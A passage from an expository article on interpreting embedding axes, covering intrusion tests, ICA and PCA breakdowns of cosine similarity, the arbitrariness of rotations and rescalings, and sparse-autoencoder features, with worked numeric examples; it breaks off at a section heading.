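Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2017), in *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, raise this objection to distance-based scores and use categories made by people instead. Their collection, SEMCAT, has about 6,500 words in 110 categories, such as metals, cooking and cars. For a category with n words, they take the 5n highest or lowest words on an axis and calculate what percentage of the category appears among them. If the metals category had 20 words and 8 of them were among the top 100 on an axis, the axis would score 40 for metals. An axis's final score is its highest across all categories and both ends.

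GloVe's axes averaged 12.0, compared with 5.1 for randomly generated vectors. Even random vectors score above zero because the best of 220 attempts will usually find some match. These results are consistent with the poor results in the intruder tests but, unlike those tests, also show degrees of readability.

The main weakness of this method is its fixed list of categories. Şenel and colleagues acknowledge that people can group words in almost unlimited ways. For example, the sun, lemons and honey are all yellow, and snails, tractors and tortoises are all slow. One of Musil and Mareček's components groups the surnames of famous people called David. A person who spotted the pattern could name it at once, but a list of everyday categories wouldn't include it.

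### From a coherent list to a name

Finding the intruder is easier than naming the axis. One question in the French study contained the words for "suffrage", "ballot box", "legislative" and "sealing". "Sealing" is clearly the intruder, but the names "elections", "parliament" and "democracy" fit the other words about equally well.

Researchers' own labels have the same problem. In *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (2024), Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira interpret one component as "polymath". Its top words are "statesman", "astronomer", "philosopher", "johann" and "mathematician". "Historical German scholars" would fit these words at least as well, but only "polymath" predicts a high score for Leonardo da Vinci, who was not German.

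A better test of a name is to give it to people and see whether it helps them. *Word Equations* (2020) ran the intrusion test with and without the axis's name as a hint. People found the intruder more often with the hint, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.040). The name therefore carried some information about the axis, although the test involved only the axis's top words and one intruder.

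People can disagree about whether two axes mean the same thing, even when they see each axis's top words. Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024), in *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*, matched axes across English, Japanese and Chinese. One match paired an English axis with the top words "boat", "sail" and "buoy" with a Japanese axis with the words for "fishing industry", "fisherman" and "whaling". Five people fluent in all three languages judged whether such axes were similar enough to count as the same. They agreed 70% of the time, compared with 53% expected by chance.

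### Clear names that explain little

Suppose the top ten words on an axis are all animals, and further down "teapot" has a value of 0.4 and "justice" has −0.3. This probably doesn't mean that teapots are more animal-like than justice. Most words lie in this middle range on most independent components, and intrusion tests don't check whether the axis's name describes the values there. Yet these small values can affect the model's judgements.

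Yamagiwa and colleagues kept only the ten largest components of each word's embedding and set the other 290 to zero. On WordSim-353, which largely measures whether words are related, the correlation with human ratings fell only from 0.71 to 0.66. On SimLex-999, which measures similarity in the strict sense, it fell from 0.26 to 0.14. A few strong components may be enough to explain why a model judges "coffee" and "cup" to be related, but judgements of strict similarity seem to depend much more on small values that are hard to name.

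Even the top words on an axis may not fit its name, because some words are ambiguous. In their 2018 paper, Şenel and colleagues trained GloVe so that each axis would line up with a concept from Roget's Thesaurus. The top words on the "taste" axis include "culture", "elegance" and "aesthetic", but also "kraków" and "warsaw". The researchers attribute this to "polish", as in refinement, sharing a vector with "Polish", which gave the Polish cities high values on the axis. A reader who relied on the axis's name would wrongly conclude that the model associates Warsaw with good taste.

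Contextual embeddings can avoid this mistake. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that "shore" had large values on a ships-and-sea axis from the language model BERT in two sentences about the coast, but a value near zero in a sentence with "shore up". The axis had the same meaning in all three sentences, but its name could help explain judgements about only some uses of the word.

An axis can be easy to interpret yet contribute almost nothing to a model's judgement. A component for famous Davids may matter when a model compares Beckham with Bowie, but is unlikely to matter when it compares soup with salad. Whitening can make this worse by enlarging directions in which the original vectors barely differ. Li and colleagues write a word's original vector as the sum s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + …, where sᵢ is the word's value on component i and aᵢ is a fixed vector for that component. Suppose two words have values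 of 5 and 4 on an easily interpreted component whose vector aᵢ has a length of 0.02. In the whitened space, the component adds 20 to their dot product. In the original space, the dot product of the two words' terms for that component is 5 × 4 × 0.02², or 0.008.

Some readable components may not reappear when a researcher repeats the analysis. ICA starts from random values, so different runs can end with different axes. Li and colleagues ran it ten times on the same English embeddings and grouped the results into 300 clusters. Only 118 clusters passed their reproducibility threshold of 0.8 out of 1. For Japanese, 64 passed. A researcher who runs ICA once can give a good name to an axis with a coherent list of words, but another run might have produced a different axis with an equally good name.

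## When different axes give the same score

Even if every run of ICA produced the same 300 readable axes, they would be only one of infinitely many sets that give exactly the same similarity scores. Rotating the axes changes how much each one contributes to a score but not the total score. Two researchers using different axes can therefore explain the same judgement differently without either making a mistake.

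### Turning the axes

The vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) both have length one. Their cosine similarity is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, and all of it comes from the first axis. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives a point (x, y) the new coordinates ((x − y)/√2, (x + y)/√2), so the vectors become roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.14, 0.99).

| | First axis | Second axis | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the turn | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
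| After the turn | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Before the rotation, someone explaining the score would mention only the first axis. After it, the second axis contributes more than the total score, and the first contributes a small negative amount. Depending on the angle of rotation, the first axis can contribute anything from −0.2 to 0.8.

The same is true with 300 axes. A rotation R satisfies RᵀR = I, so the dot product of two rotated vectors, (Ru)ᵀ(Rv), equals uᵀRᵀRv = uᵀv. Rotation preserves lengths for the same reason, so no cosine changes.

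Both breakdowns are correct. A walker who ends up 5 kilometres from home can describe the trip as 3 kilometres east and 4 north, or as 5 kilometres along the road to the station. The non-arbitrary condition therefore requires a good reason to prefer one breakdown, not that only one be true.

A short breakdown of one pair's score isn't enough reason to prefer a set of axes. One can always lay an axis along one of the two word vectors, as in the original coordinates above, and the whole score will fall on that axis. But that requires new axes for every pair. It is much harder to find a single set of axes that gives short breakdowns for most pairs in the vocabulary.

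### "Ultraviolet" and "light"

Independent components explain similarity scores fairly well. In *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024) multiply two words' values on each component and treat the product as the meaning the words share along that axis. They applied independent component analysis (ICA) to GloVe's 300-number vectors and scaled the results to length one, then did the same with principal components, the axes along which the data vary most. ICA only rotates the whitened principal components, so "ultraviolet" and "light" have a cosine similarity of 0.485 either way, but the five largest products look very different.

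| Independent component | Product | Principal component | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| [spectrum] | 0.296 | 1 | 0.024 |
| [chemistry] | 0.030 | 80 | 0.022 |
| [function words] | 0.022 | 131 | 0.020 |
| [boxing] | 0.014 | 152 | 0.019 |
| [police] | 0.007 | 60 | 0.017 |

The [spectrum] axis alone accounts for 61% of the score, while the top five principal components together account for 21%. The [boxing] axis probably appears because of "light heavyweight". The principal components have no names because their top words have no obvious theme. For example, the top words of component 80 include "zhongshan", "solar", "shyh" and "wafers".

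"Light" and "ultraviolet" are the two highest-scoring words on the [spectrum] axis, so this pair is about as favourable an example as possible. Other pairs are less clear-cut. The [space] axis contributes 0.155 of the 0.260 similarity between "ultraviolet" and "spacecraft".

Yamagiwa and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds more widely by adding up only the largest products for each pair of words. On eight sets of similarity ratings and 30 analogy tasks, these shortened scores worked consistently better with independent components than with principal components. They also ran ICA separately on GloVe and four contextual models and found more than 100 axes with similar top words in all five, while principal components showed no such agreement. Both results are reasons to prefer independent components, and neither depends on a hand-picked pair.

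An axis's share of the score still varies between models. When "ultraviolet" and "light" appeared in the same sentence, an axis named [light] contributed most to the score in both GPT-2 and Pythia-160m. It contributed 0.388 of the 0.699 score in Pythia, but only 0.186 of the 0.576 score in GPT-2.

### Choosing which axes to mention

An explanation can't list 300 products, so Yamagiwa and colleagues propose a statistical test for deciding which ones to report. If two words have nothing to do with each other, each of their coordinates behaves like a random draw from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/d, where d is the number of axes. With 300 axes, a typical coordinate is about 0.058 in size. The product of two such draws is usually much smaller, with a standard deviation of 1/d, or 0.0033. Its exact distribution has the density

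(d/π) K₀(d|z|)

where z is the product and K₀ is a modified Bessel function, which here gives a curve with a sharp peak at zero and long tails. From this one can calculate the probability of a product at least as large as the observed one. Because there are 300 axes to search, the test multiplies this probability by 300 (the Bonferroni correction) and keeps the axis if the result is below 0.05.

For "ultraviolet" and "light", [spectrum] passes by a very wide margin, [chemistry] passes with 0.004, and [function words] narrowly fails with 0.0507. Oddly, [chemistry] passes for the pair even though it fails the corresponding test for "light" alone, as Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge.

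A more serious limitation is that the first principal component also passes the test, with 0.033. A researcher who had started with principal components would therefore report that component as a statistically significant reason for the same score. The test can identify unusually large contributions on the axes a researcher has chosen, but it can't justify choosing those axes.

### Whitening can change the score

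Both columns of the table split a score from a whitened space into parts. Unlike rotation, whitening changes cosines. Suppose a vocabulary's values average zero on two uncorrelated axes, with standard deviations of 3 and 1. Two words at (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine similarity of (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Whitening divides each coordinate by its axis's standard deviation, which moves the words to (1, 1) and (1, −1) and lowers their cosine similarity to 0.

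Suppose ICA then turns the whitened axes by 45 degrees, so that each word lies exactly on its own axis. The natural explanation, that the words have no meaning in common, would fit the whitened score of 0 but not the original score of 0.8.

In the original space, the two new axes point towards (3, 1) and (3, −1), which are only 37 degrees apart, and all the similarity comes from this overlap. If one word is the sum s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … and another is t₁a₁ + t₂a₂ + …, their dot product is

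Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢtⱼ (aᵢ · aⱼ)

When the axes are at right angles, only the terms with i = j remain, so each axis contributes its own share of the score. Independent components are at right angles in the whitened space but usually not in the original one. Principal components are at right angles in both, so after the average is subtracted from every vector, they can split the original score exactly.

Yamagiwa and colleagues list as a limitation that the whitened embeddings differ from the originals. If a search engine whitens its vectors before comparing them, the explanation applies to its scores. Otherwise, anyone using the explanation should first check that the original cosine is close to the whitened one, because a breakdown of 0.485 doesn't explain a score of, say, 0.7.

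### Rescaling the axes

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, go further and show that some training methods leave the original cosine arbitrary as well. They studied simple recommendation models of the kind that might suggest films. The data are a matrix X with a row for each user and a column for each item. The model learns two matrices, A and B, such that XABᵀ is close to X. The rows of XA are the users' embeddings, the rows of B are the items' embeddings, and the dot product of a user and an item predicts the user's interest. Training minimises

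‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

where the first part measures the prediction error and the second is a penalty on large numbers, with a strength of λ.

A and B appear here only as the product ABᵀ, so we can multiply the columns of A by any positive numbers and divide the matching columns of B by the same numbers without changing the predictions or the penalty. If D is the diagonal matrix of these numbers, then (AD)(BD⁻¹)ᵀ = ADD⁻¹Bᵀ = ABᵀ. The cosines between items do change. In the invented example below, one user's second coordinate is multiplied by 3 and two items' second coordinates are divided by 3.

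| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| User | (2, 1) | (2, 3) |
| Item 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1/3) |
| Item 2 | (1, −1) | (1, −1/3) |
| Predicted interest in item 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Predicted interest in item 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Cosine of the two items | 0 | 0.8 |

Training gives no reason to prefer either version. In an extreme case where the model has as many dimensions as items, Steck and colleagues found a rescaling that puts every item's vector at right angles to all the others. Each item is then similar only to itself, which they call "quite a bizarre result", though the model's predictions don't change.

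Whether this problem arises depends on the penalty. If the training objective penalises the two matrices separately, with λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²), stretching one and shrinking the other changes the penalty. The solution is then unique apart from rotations, though Steck and colleagues leave open whether its cosines are the best measure of similarity. In their simulation of 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups, three reasonable rescalings under the first penalty gave visibly different patterns of similarity between the items.

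The derivation covers only linear models, but Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have similar problems or worse. Word2vec has the same freedom in principle. During training, it keeps two vectors for each word, one for when it is the central word and one for when it is a neighbour, and the training objective depends only on dot products between central vectors and neighbour vectors. In practice, the starting values and the training procedure settle the scale, but not necessarily in the way that best reflects meaning.

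### Two replies from 2026

One remedy Steck and colleagues suggest is training the model on cosine similarity. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, argues that this removes the problem. If training forces every item's vector to have a length of one, stretching an axis will usually give some vectors the wrong length, so the optimiser can't do it. Normalising the vectors after training doesn't help, because cosine similarity already divides by the lengths and the arbitrary stretching has already changed the angles.

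Bouhsine's proof does not account for some special arrangements of items. Two items at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) can move to (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), which keeps their lengths at one but raises their cosine from 0 to 0.5. With thousands of items pointing in varied directions, such an arrangement is very unlikely, so the conclusion holds in practice. Bouhsine also accepts that the original warning applies to recommendation models trained on plain dot products.

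Many sentence embedding models normalise their vectors during training, so this objection doesn't apply to their cosine similarities. Their axes are still arbitrary, though. Bouhsine considers it an advantage that no direction on the sphere of unit vectors is special, but naming the directions requires some of them to stand out from the rest.

*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) extends the argument to the hidden layers of neural networks. Suppose one layer produces a vector h and the next computes Wh. Replacing h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹, where D is any invertible matrix, leaves the network's output unchanged but can change the cosines between the layer's vectors a good deal. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, such a replacement changed them by 0.13 on average.

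Cain also compared each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after. The overlap (the number of images on both lists divided by the number on either list) averaged 0.72. With lists of ten, this means that about eight neighbours stayed the same, so Cain's figure of 28% of neighbours changing is too high.

Cain recommends that researchers either rely on quantities that no such replacement affects or choose their coordinates explicitly, for example by whitening. Which replacements are harmless depends on what the model outputs. When a chatbot answers in words, the cosines between its hidden vectors aren't its output, so Cain's argument applies in full. When an embedding model outputs the cosine itself, stretching an axis would change the model's judgements, and only rotations and reflections are harmless. But even a rotation changes each axis's share of the cosine. A breakdown by axes therefore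 can't meet the first, stricter of Cain's two recommendations, and anyone who offers one has to justify the choice of axes.

### Sparse autoencoders

The best reason to prefer one set of axes over another would be that the model builds its vectors from those directions. A sentence about a tennis final in London involves tennis, a championship and England, but not the thousands of other topics a sentence could be about. If the model has a direction for each possible topic and adds up the few that apply, those directions are a better choice of axes than any others.

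Researchers look for such directions with sparse autoencoders, which work much like SPINE, the small network that made word vectors sparse. A sparse autoencoder turns an embedding h into a long list of activations, z = σ(Wh + b), where σ sets most of the entries to zero. The common TopK version keeps only the k largest. The autoencoder then rebuilds the embedding as z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c, a weighted sum of directions from a learned dictionary plus a constant vector c. Researchers call each direction, together with its activation, a feature. To name a feature, they usually have a language model read the texts that activate it most and describe what those texts have in common.

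The dictionary has more directions than the embedding has coordinates, so the directions can't all be at right angles. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a dictionary of 12,288 features for the 1,024-number embeddings of e5-large-v2, with 32 features active at a time. Nearly all pairs of directions are close to perpendicular, and the rebuilt embeddings miss less than 8% of the variance. But when two sentences have 32 active features each, their dot product has 1,024 terms, each pairing a feature from one with a feature from the other. At most 32 of these terms pair a feature with itself, so the many small overlaps between different features could still add up to a noticeable part of the score.

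Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, used a sparse autoencoder to explain the rankings of a search model, SimLM. With 32 active features, the rebuilt embeddings ranked documents in nearly the same order as the originals (a rank correlation of 0.93), but a standard measure of search quality fell by 20%. With 128 active features it fell by only 10%, but the features were harder to interpret. In an intruder test with ten passages per question, a language model identified the intruder 86% of the time with 32 active features and 76% with 128.

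Park and colleagues then showed people a query, two documents and the names of the active features, and asked which document SimLM had ranked higher. People were right more than 90% of the time. They might have just picked the more relevant document, but that strategy would have failed on one set of questions, where SimLM had placed a document not marked as relevant among its top 1,000 results and left out the one that was. People still answered 92% of these questions correctly, which suggests that the features helped them anticipate the model's mistakes.

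Erasure tests also give some support. *Xetrieval* (Cai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) explains a search score by listing the features that a query and a document share. Removing the shared directions from the document's embedding lowered its similarity to the query on all seven data sets, while removing features that only the document had didn't lower it on average. This shows that the shared directions affect the score, but not that they are the right axes. Removing almost any direction in which both vectors have a positive value will lower their cosine, and removing the query's own direction would reduce it to zero.

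The feature names in these explanations may also describe something other than the embedding. To get more specific features, Cai and colleagues trained small networks to predict the embedding a document would have if its text were a summary, a statement of purpose or a set of questions and answers. In their example, a query about Karl Marx's account of profit matched a passage through the feature "surplus value and capitalist profit". That label is much more informative than the ordinary autoencoder's "detailed explanations of concepts", but the feature was active only in the predicted embeddings, not in the passage's own.

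### The theory of atomic features

In October 2026, a theory appeared that would explain why some axes are special. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, start from the assumption that the embedding of any text x is exactly Az(x). The columns of A are M directions, and z(x) gives the strength of each feature in the text. No strength is negative, and at most K of them are above zero. Their uniqueness theorem needs two further assumptions:

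- The directions are distinct enough that different short lists of features never give the same vector. Formally, ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for some fixed γ above zero and every v with at most 2K nonzero entries.
- The texts are varied enough. For every set of K features, there are texts that use exactly those features, in proportions so varied that a finite number of smaller subspaces can't contain them all.

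Under these assumptions, Peng and colleagues proved that no other dictionary of this kind can reproduce all the embeddings as efficiently. Any dictionary needs at least K features for some texts. A dictionary with the same number of directions and the same K as the original can differ from it only in the order of the directions, and a dictionary with fewer directions needs at least 2K features for some texts.

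They compare the choice of axes to the choice of vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day might save a word by using "pavementtree" for both. To describe a tree on its own, this person would then need a second word meaning "without the pavement". Separate words for "tree" and "pavement" are more efficient once there are enough different scenes to describe. Similarly, rotated axes can reproduce every embedding, but most texts would then have nonzero values on many of the axes.

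The theorem doesn't prove that real embeddings meet its assumptions, and Peng and colleagues don't claim that it does. The second assumption seems especially unlikely to hold exactly. For example, two of the features they found are about half-angle identities in trigonometry and species of milkvetch. For the assumption to hold, there would have to be texts that combine these two with every possible selection of other features.

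Real autoencoders are also too small to hold every feature, and they reproduce embeddings only approximately. Peng and colleagues therefore proved a second result, the recovery principle. If the training texts are varied enough and the autoencoder uses the right number of active features, it will find the most common atomic features first and add rarer ones as it grows. This gives three predictions:

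1. Many features in a small dictionary will reappear in every larger one.
2. Dictionaries trained on different texts will share the features that are common in both.
3. Large enough dictionaries will contain both broad features, such as "food", and narrow ones, such as "hash browns".

Peng and colleagues tested these on two large embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. They counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. In the 4,096-feature dictionaries, 72.6% of Gemini's directions and 69.4% of Nemotron's had a match in all five larger dictionaries. Between dictionaries trained on different texts, 26% to 59% of directions matched. Principal components computed from the same texts matched at most 15% of the time, with a median of 1%.

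The third prediction explains the older puzzle of why a broad feature often splits into narrower ones and disappears as dictionaries grow. This splitting can make the right level of detail seem arbitrary. In the Gemini dictionaries, it happened to a feature for words starting with "a". The table shows how often that feature was active for words starting with each of three pairs of letters.

| Dictionary size | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
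|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" had each absorbed part of the general "a" direction. The largest dictionary again had a general feature, alongside the narrow ones. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed more active features in the smaller dictionaries, so too strict a limit on active features may have caused the splitting.

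These are the best results so far for the view that embeddings have natural axes. In thousands of dimensions, two random directions almost never have a cosine near 0.7, so the matches can't be accidents. But a cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees, the same rotation that changed the first axis's share from 0.6 to −0.1 in the opening example. A feature can therefore count as persistent and still make quite different contributions to the same score in different dictionaries.

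Hierarchies cause a similar difficulty within the theory. Suppose the features "food" and "potatoes" have perpendicular directions a and b of length one, and two recipes both have the vector a + b. Their dot product is 2, with 1 from each feature. But a + b also equals 2a + (b − a). In this version, "food" has a strength of 2, "potatoes" has the direction b − a, and each is active for the same texts as before. The dot product is still 2, but "food" now contributes 4 on its own, "potatoes" contributes 2, and the overlap between them subtracts 4. Peng and colleagues note that the directions aren't strictly unique when one feature always accompanies another. The theory can therefore identify which features two texts share without determining how much each contributes to their similarity.

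### Random seeds and random baselines

Earlier evidence suggested the opposite. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. Only 30% of the features appeared in both autoencoders when each had 131,000 features for a layer of Llama 3 8B, and 42% did when each had 32,000 for the much smaller Pythia 160M. Many of the unshared features could still be named clearly. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, while its closest counterpart in the other autoencoder responded to short groups of letters inside longer words.

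Larger dictionaries overlapped less in these tests, while *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports a 93.3% match between runs for dictionaries of just 15 features. The lower overlap in larger dictionaries doesn't necessarily contradict Peng and colleagues, who mostly asked whether a small dictionary's features survive in larger ones rather than whether two large dictionaries agree. If common features are stable and rare ones aren't, a large dictionary can contain many stable features and still have a low overall match. Paulo and Belrose also used a stricter rule, which required both the direction and the weights that activate it to match, and they studied layers inside language models instead of finished embeddings.

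In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether autoencoders can find the right directions when the researchers already know them. They made artificial vectors with 100 coordinates from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four kinds of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three found only 7% to 9% of the features. TopK, the kind that Peng and colleagues used, found 43%. The autoencoders found mostly the common features, as the recovery principle predicts. A researcher who checked only how well they rebuilt the vectors could not have told how many features they had missed.

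Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on two real language models while holding some of the autoencoders' parts at or near random values. In one version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The restricted autoencoders did almost as well as ordinary ones on the usual measures.

| Measure | Ordinary | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
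| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well names predict activations | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known properties | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits | 0.72 | 0.73 |

An accurate name for a feature therefore doesn't show that the model builds its vectors from that direction, even if the feature is useful for changing what the model does. Finding the same feature in several dictionaries is better evidence, provided that the dictionaries start from different random values, because random directions wouldn't recur.

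In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often individual features reappeared across 96 autoencoders trained on the same layer of GPT-2 with different starting values. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. Removing stable features damaged the rebuilt vectors much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words, while stable ones more often related to phrases or broader groups of meanings.

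The individual unstable features changed direction from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of the space each time, so they weren't just noise. The same thing happened on a smaller scale in the opening example, where the axes turned within a fixed plane and the plane's total contribution to the score stayed at 0.6. When a group of features is unstable, a researcher can therefore report the group's total contribution, which doesn't depend on the axes inside it, and name individual axes only where they persist across runs.

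## Principal components: what variance shows and hides

Principal component analysis (PCA) gives the same axes each time it is applied to the same vectors, although an axis may point the opposite way and axes with equal variance may come out mixed. Sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis start from random values, so their axes can differ from one run to the next. PCA also ranks the axes, starting with the one along which the vectors vary most. A researcher can therefore easily reduce 300 numbers to five by keeping only the first five components, and then name them. The names will explain the model's judgements only if the judgements depend mainly on the directions with the most variance.

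### PCA on six words

The table shows invented two-number vectors for six words and what PCA does with them.

| Word | Vector | Centred | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (26, 21) | (12, 9) | 15 | 0 |
| wolf | (19, 22) | (5, 10) | 10 | 5 |
| lamb | (21, 11) | (7, −1) | 5 | −5 |
| pillow | (13, 5) | (−1, −7) | −5 | −5 |
| knife | (3, 10) | (−11, −2) | −10 | 5 |
| table | (2, 3) | (−12, −9) | −15 | 0 |

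The calculation has four steps:

1. Centre the vectors. Their average is (14, 12), so subtract 14 from every first number and 12 from every second number.
2. Find the direction of greatest variance. A word's score along a direction is the dot product of its centred vector with an arrow of length one. The best direction makes the squares of the scores add up to as much as possible. Along the first original coordinate they add up to 484, and along the second to 316. The maximum is 700, along the arrow (0.8, 0.6).
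3. Find the best remaining direction at right angles to the first. With two coordinates, only (−0.6, 0.8) is left, and the squares add up to 100.
4. Score the words. Dog gets 12 × 0.8 + 9 × 0.6 = 15 on the first component.

With 300 coordinates, step 3 repeats until there are 300 components. If the rows of X are the centred vectors, the components are the eigenvectors of XᵀX, the directions u for which XᵀXu = λu. The eigenvalue λ is the sum of squares along u.

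The first component has animals at one end and objects at the other, so a researcher might name it "living". The second has "wolf" and "knife" at the top and "lamb" and "pillow" at the bottom, which suggests "danger". "Living" accounts for 700 of the total variance of 800, or 87.5%, and "danger" accounts for the other 12.5%. Without "danger", however, the model could not rank "dog" above "lamb" in similarity to "wolf". With both components, the centred vector for "wolf" has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with "dog" and 0.32 with "lamb". On the first component alone, both figures are 1.

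### How components get their names

Researchers usually name a component by looking at the words that score highest and lowest on it, or the words whose vectors point most nearly along it. They can also correlate its scores with an existing measurement, such as human ratings of danger or how often each word occurs in a large body of text. If the second component's scores rise and fall with the danger ratings, that supports naming it "danger", though a correlation of 0.7 would still leave about half of the variation in the scores unexplained.

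Researchers in other fields often name a component by its loadings, the weights it gives to the original columns. In the six-word example the loadings are 0.8 and 0.6, but these don't help us name the component because an embedding's coordinates have no labels. Loadings are useful when the columns have names, as with scales built from opposite words. In that case they can point to the classic dimensions of evaluation, potency and activity.

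### Why leading components can reflect real topics

There is now a mathematical explanation of why the leading components of word2vec vectors often have a clear theme. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, simplified word2vec's training objective until they could solve it. In their version, training fits the dot product of words i and j to

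Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ))

where Pᵢⱼ is how often the two words occur near each other and PᵢPⱼ is how often they would do so by chance. M is 0 for two words that occur together exactly as often as chance predicts, 1 if they do so three times as often, and −2 if they never do.

The eigenvectors of M are patterns of co-occurrence across the whole vocabulary. When the word vectors start small and random, the model learns these patterns one at a time, strongest first. A pattern of strength λ emerges after about (1/λ) ln(λ/s²) units of time, where s² is the vectors' initial variance along it. If s² is 0.001, a pattern of strength 10 takes 0.92 units of time and one of strength 5 takes 1.70. The variance along each pattern then levels off at λ. A model with 200 numbers per word learns the 200 strongest patterns, and each principal component of its vectors matches one of them.

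Rotating word2vec's vectors doesn't change its training objective, but PCA finds the same patterns however the vectors are rotated, and those patterns come from the text the model learned from. This is a good reason to prefer principal components to other axes.

Karkada and colleagues trained both versions on 2 billion words of Wikipedia. The simplified model completed 65.1% of a standard set of analogies, such as "man is to woman as king is to queen", and the real word2vec completed 68.0%. Their components also had similar themes. These are some of the words closest to five of word2vec's components:

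| Component | Closest words include |
|---|---|
| 1 | jones, scott, gary, frank |
| 2 | government, council, national, state |
| 3 | adjacent, located, built, surface |
| 11 | combat, enemy, naval, artillery |
| 100 | il, northern, worker, oak |

The researchers describe the first three components as biography, government and geography, which are common topics on Wikipedia. "Biography" is slightly too broad, since the words listed for the first component are all personal names. By component 100, there is no identifiable theme. A model trained on recipes would presumably have different leading components, so the names describe the training text as much as the model.

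Even components with clear topics may not explain a particular judgement. Karkada and colleagues subtracted the vectors of word pairs such as "went" and "going" to see which components separate them. No single component did, and the average difference was concentrated in a handful, many of them related to history or change over time. Explaining why the model treats "went" and "going" differently would require combining several topics, none of which is grammatical tense.

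The theory simplifies word2vec. It uses one vector per word instead of two, and it weights word pairs in a way that only approximates the real program. In word2vec, the patterns mix slightly during training. The order of learning can depend on the training objective. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) reports that reweighting the objective made a simplified model of next-word prediction learn all the patterns at the same time.

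### One concept on many components

Two follow-up studies from 2026 support the view that principal components reflect real patterns in language, but also make the components harder to name. The first, *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026), examines words for times and places. How often two months occur together in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. The researchers proved that when it depends only on that distance, the components of the months' vectors are waves. The first two complete one cycle a year, the next two complete two, and so on. The table shows one wave of each kind.

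| Month | One cycle | Two cycles |
|---|---|---|
| January | 1 | 1 |
| April | 0 | −1 |
| July | −1 | 1 |
| October | 0 | −1 |

Someone looking at the months with the highest and lowest values in the first column would probably name it "winter and summer". The second column follows the same calendar but goes through two cycles a year instead of one, so it groups January with July. A reader might name it "extreme temperatures", but it contains no new concept.

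The two waves with one cycle also have equal variance, so PCA can return any rotation of them. One analysis might produce a component running from January to July and another an equally valid component running from March to September.

The calendar pattern is robust. When Karkada and colleagues erased the data on how often months occur with one another, the months still formed a circle in the right order. Many other words, such as "ski", "beach" and "hurricane", are seasonal, and their links to the months were enough to restore the circle. The researchers also found the predicted shapes in text embedding models and large language models. For historical years, a linear formula recovers the date more precisely as it includes more of the waves, so no single component represents "year".

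The second study, Nava and Wyart's *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026), looked at categories using WordNet, a database that records, for example, that an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal. Words closer together in this tree co-occur more often, and each extra step between them cuts their average value of M by about 71%. Nava and Wyart proved that, given this pattern, the leading components split the tree from coarse to fine. For a small tree of organisms, the first component varies only with how general a word is, the second separates animals from plants, and the third and fourth separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. With the fitted curve, the split between animals and plants has about 1.5 times the variance of each finer split. They confirmed the coarse-to-fine order in word2vec and also found it in the vectors that Google's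 Gemma 2B model uses to predict its next word.

The leading components can therefore help explain coarse judgements, such as that an owl is more like a trout than like an oak. Judgements between two kinds of bird depend on later components with less variance. Ties are a problem here too, because the third and fourth components have equal variance. PCA could just as well return a component with birds and flowers at one end and fish and trees at the other. Nava and Wyart had to choose a direction within the space of these two components to show the clean splits in a figure.

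Some components may be unreadable even without ties. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) finds that, in a theoretical model where words have several two-valued attributes, some eigenvectors encode products of attributes. If male and royal both count as +1, and female and common as −1, the product is +1 for "king" and "woman" and −1 for "queen" and "man". Few people would guess this rule from the words at each end of the component.

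### Frequency and noise

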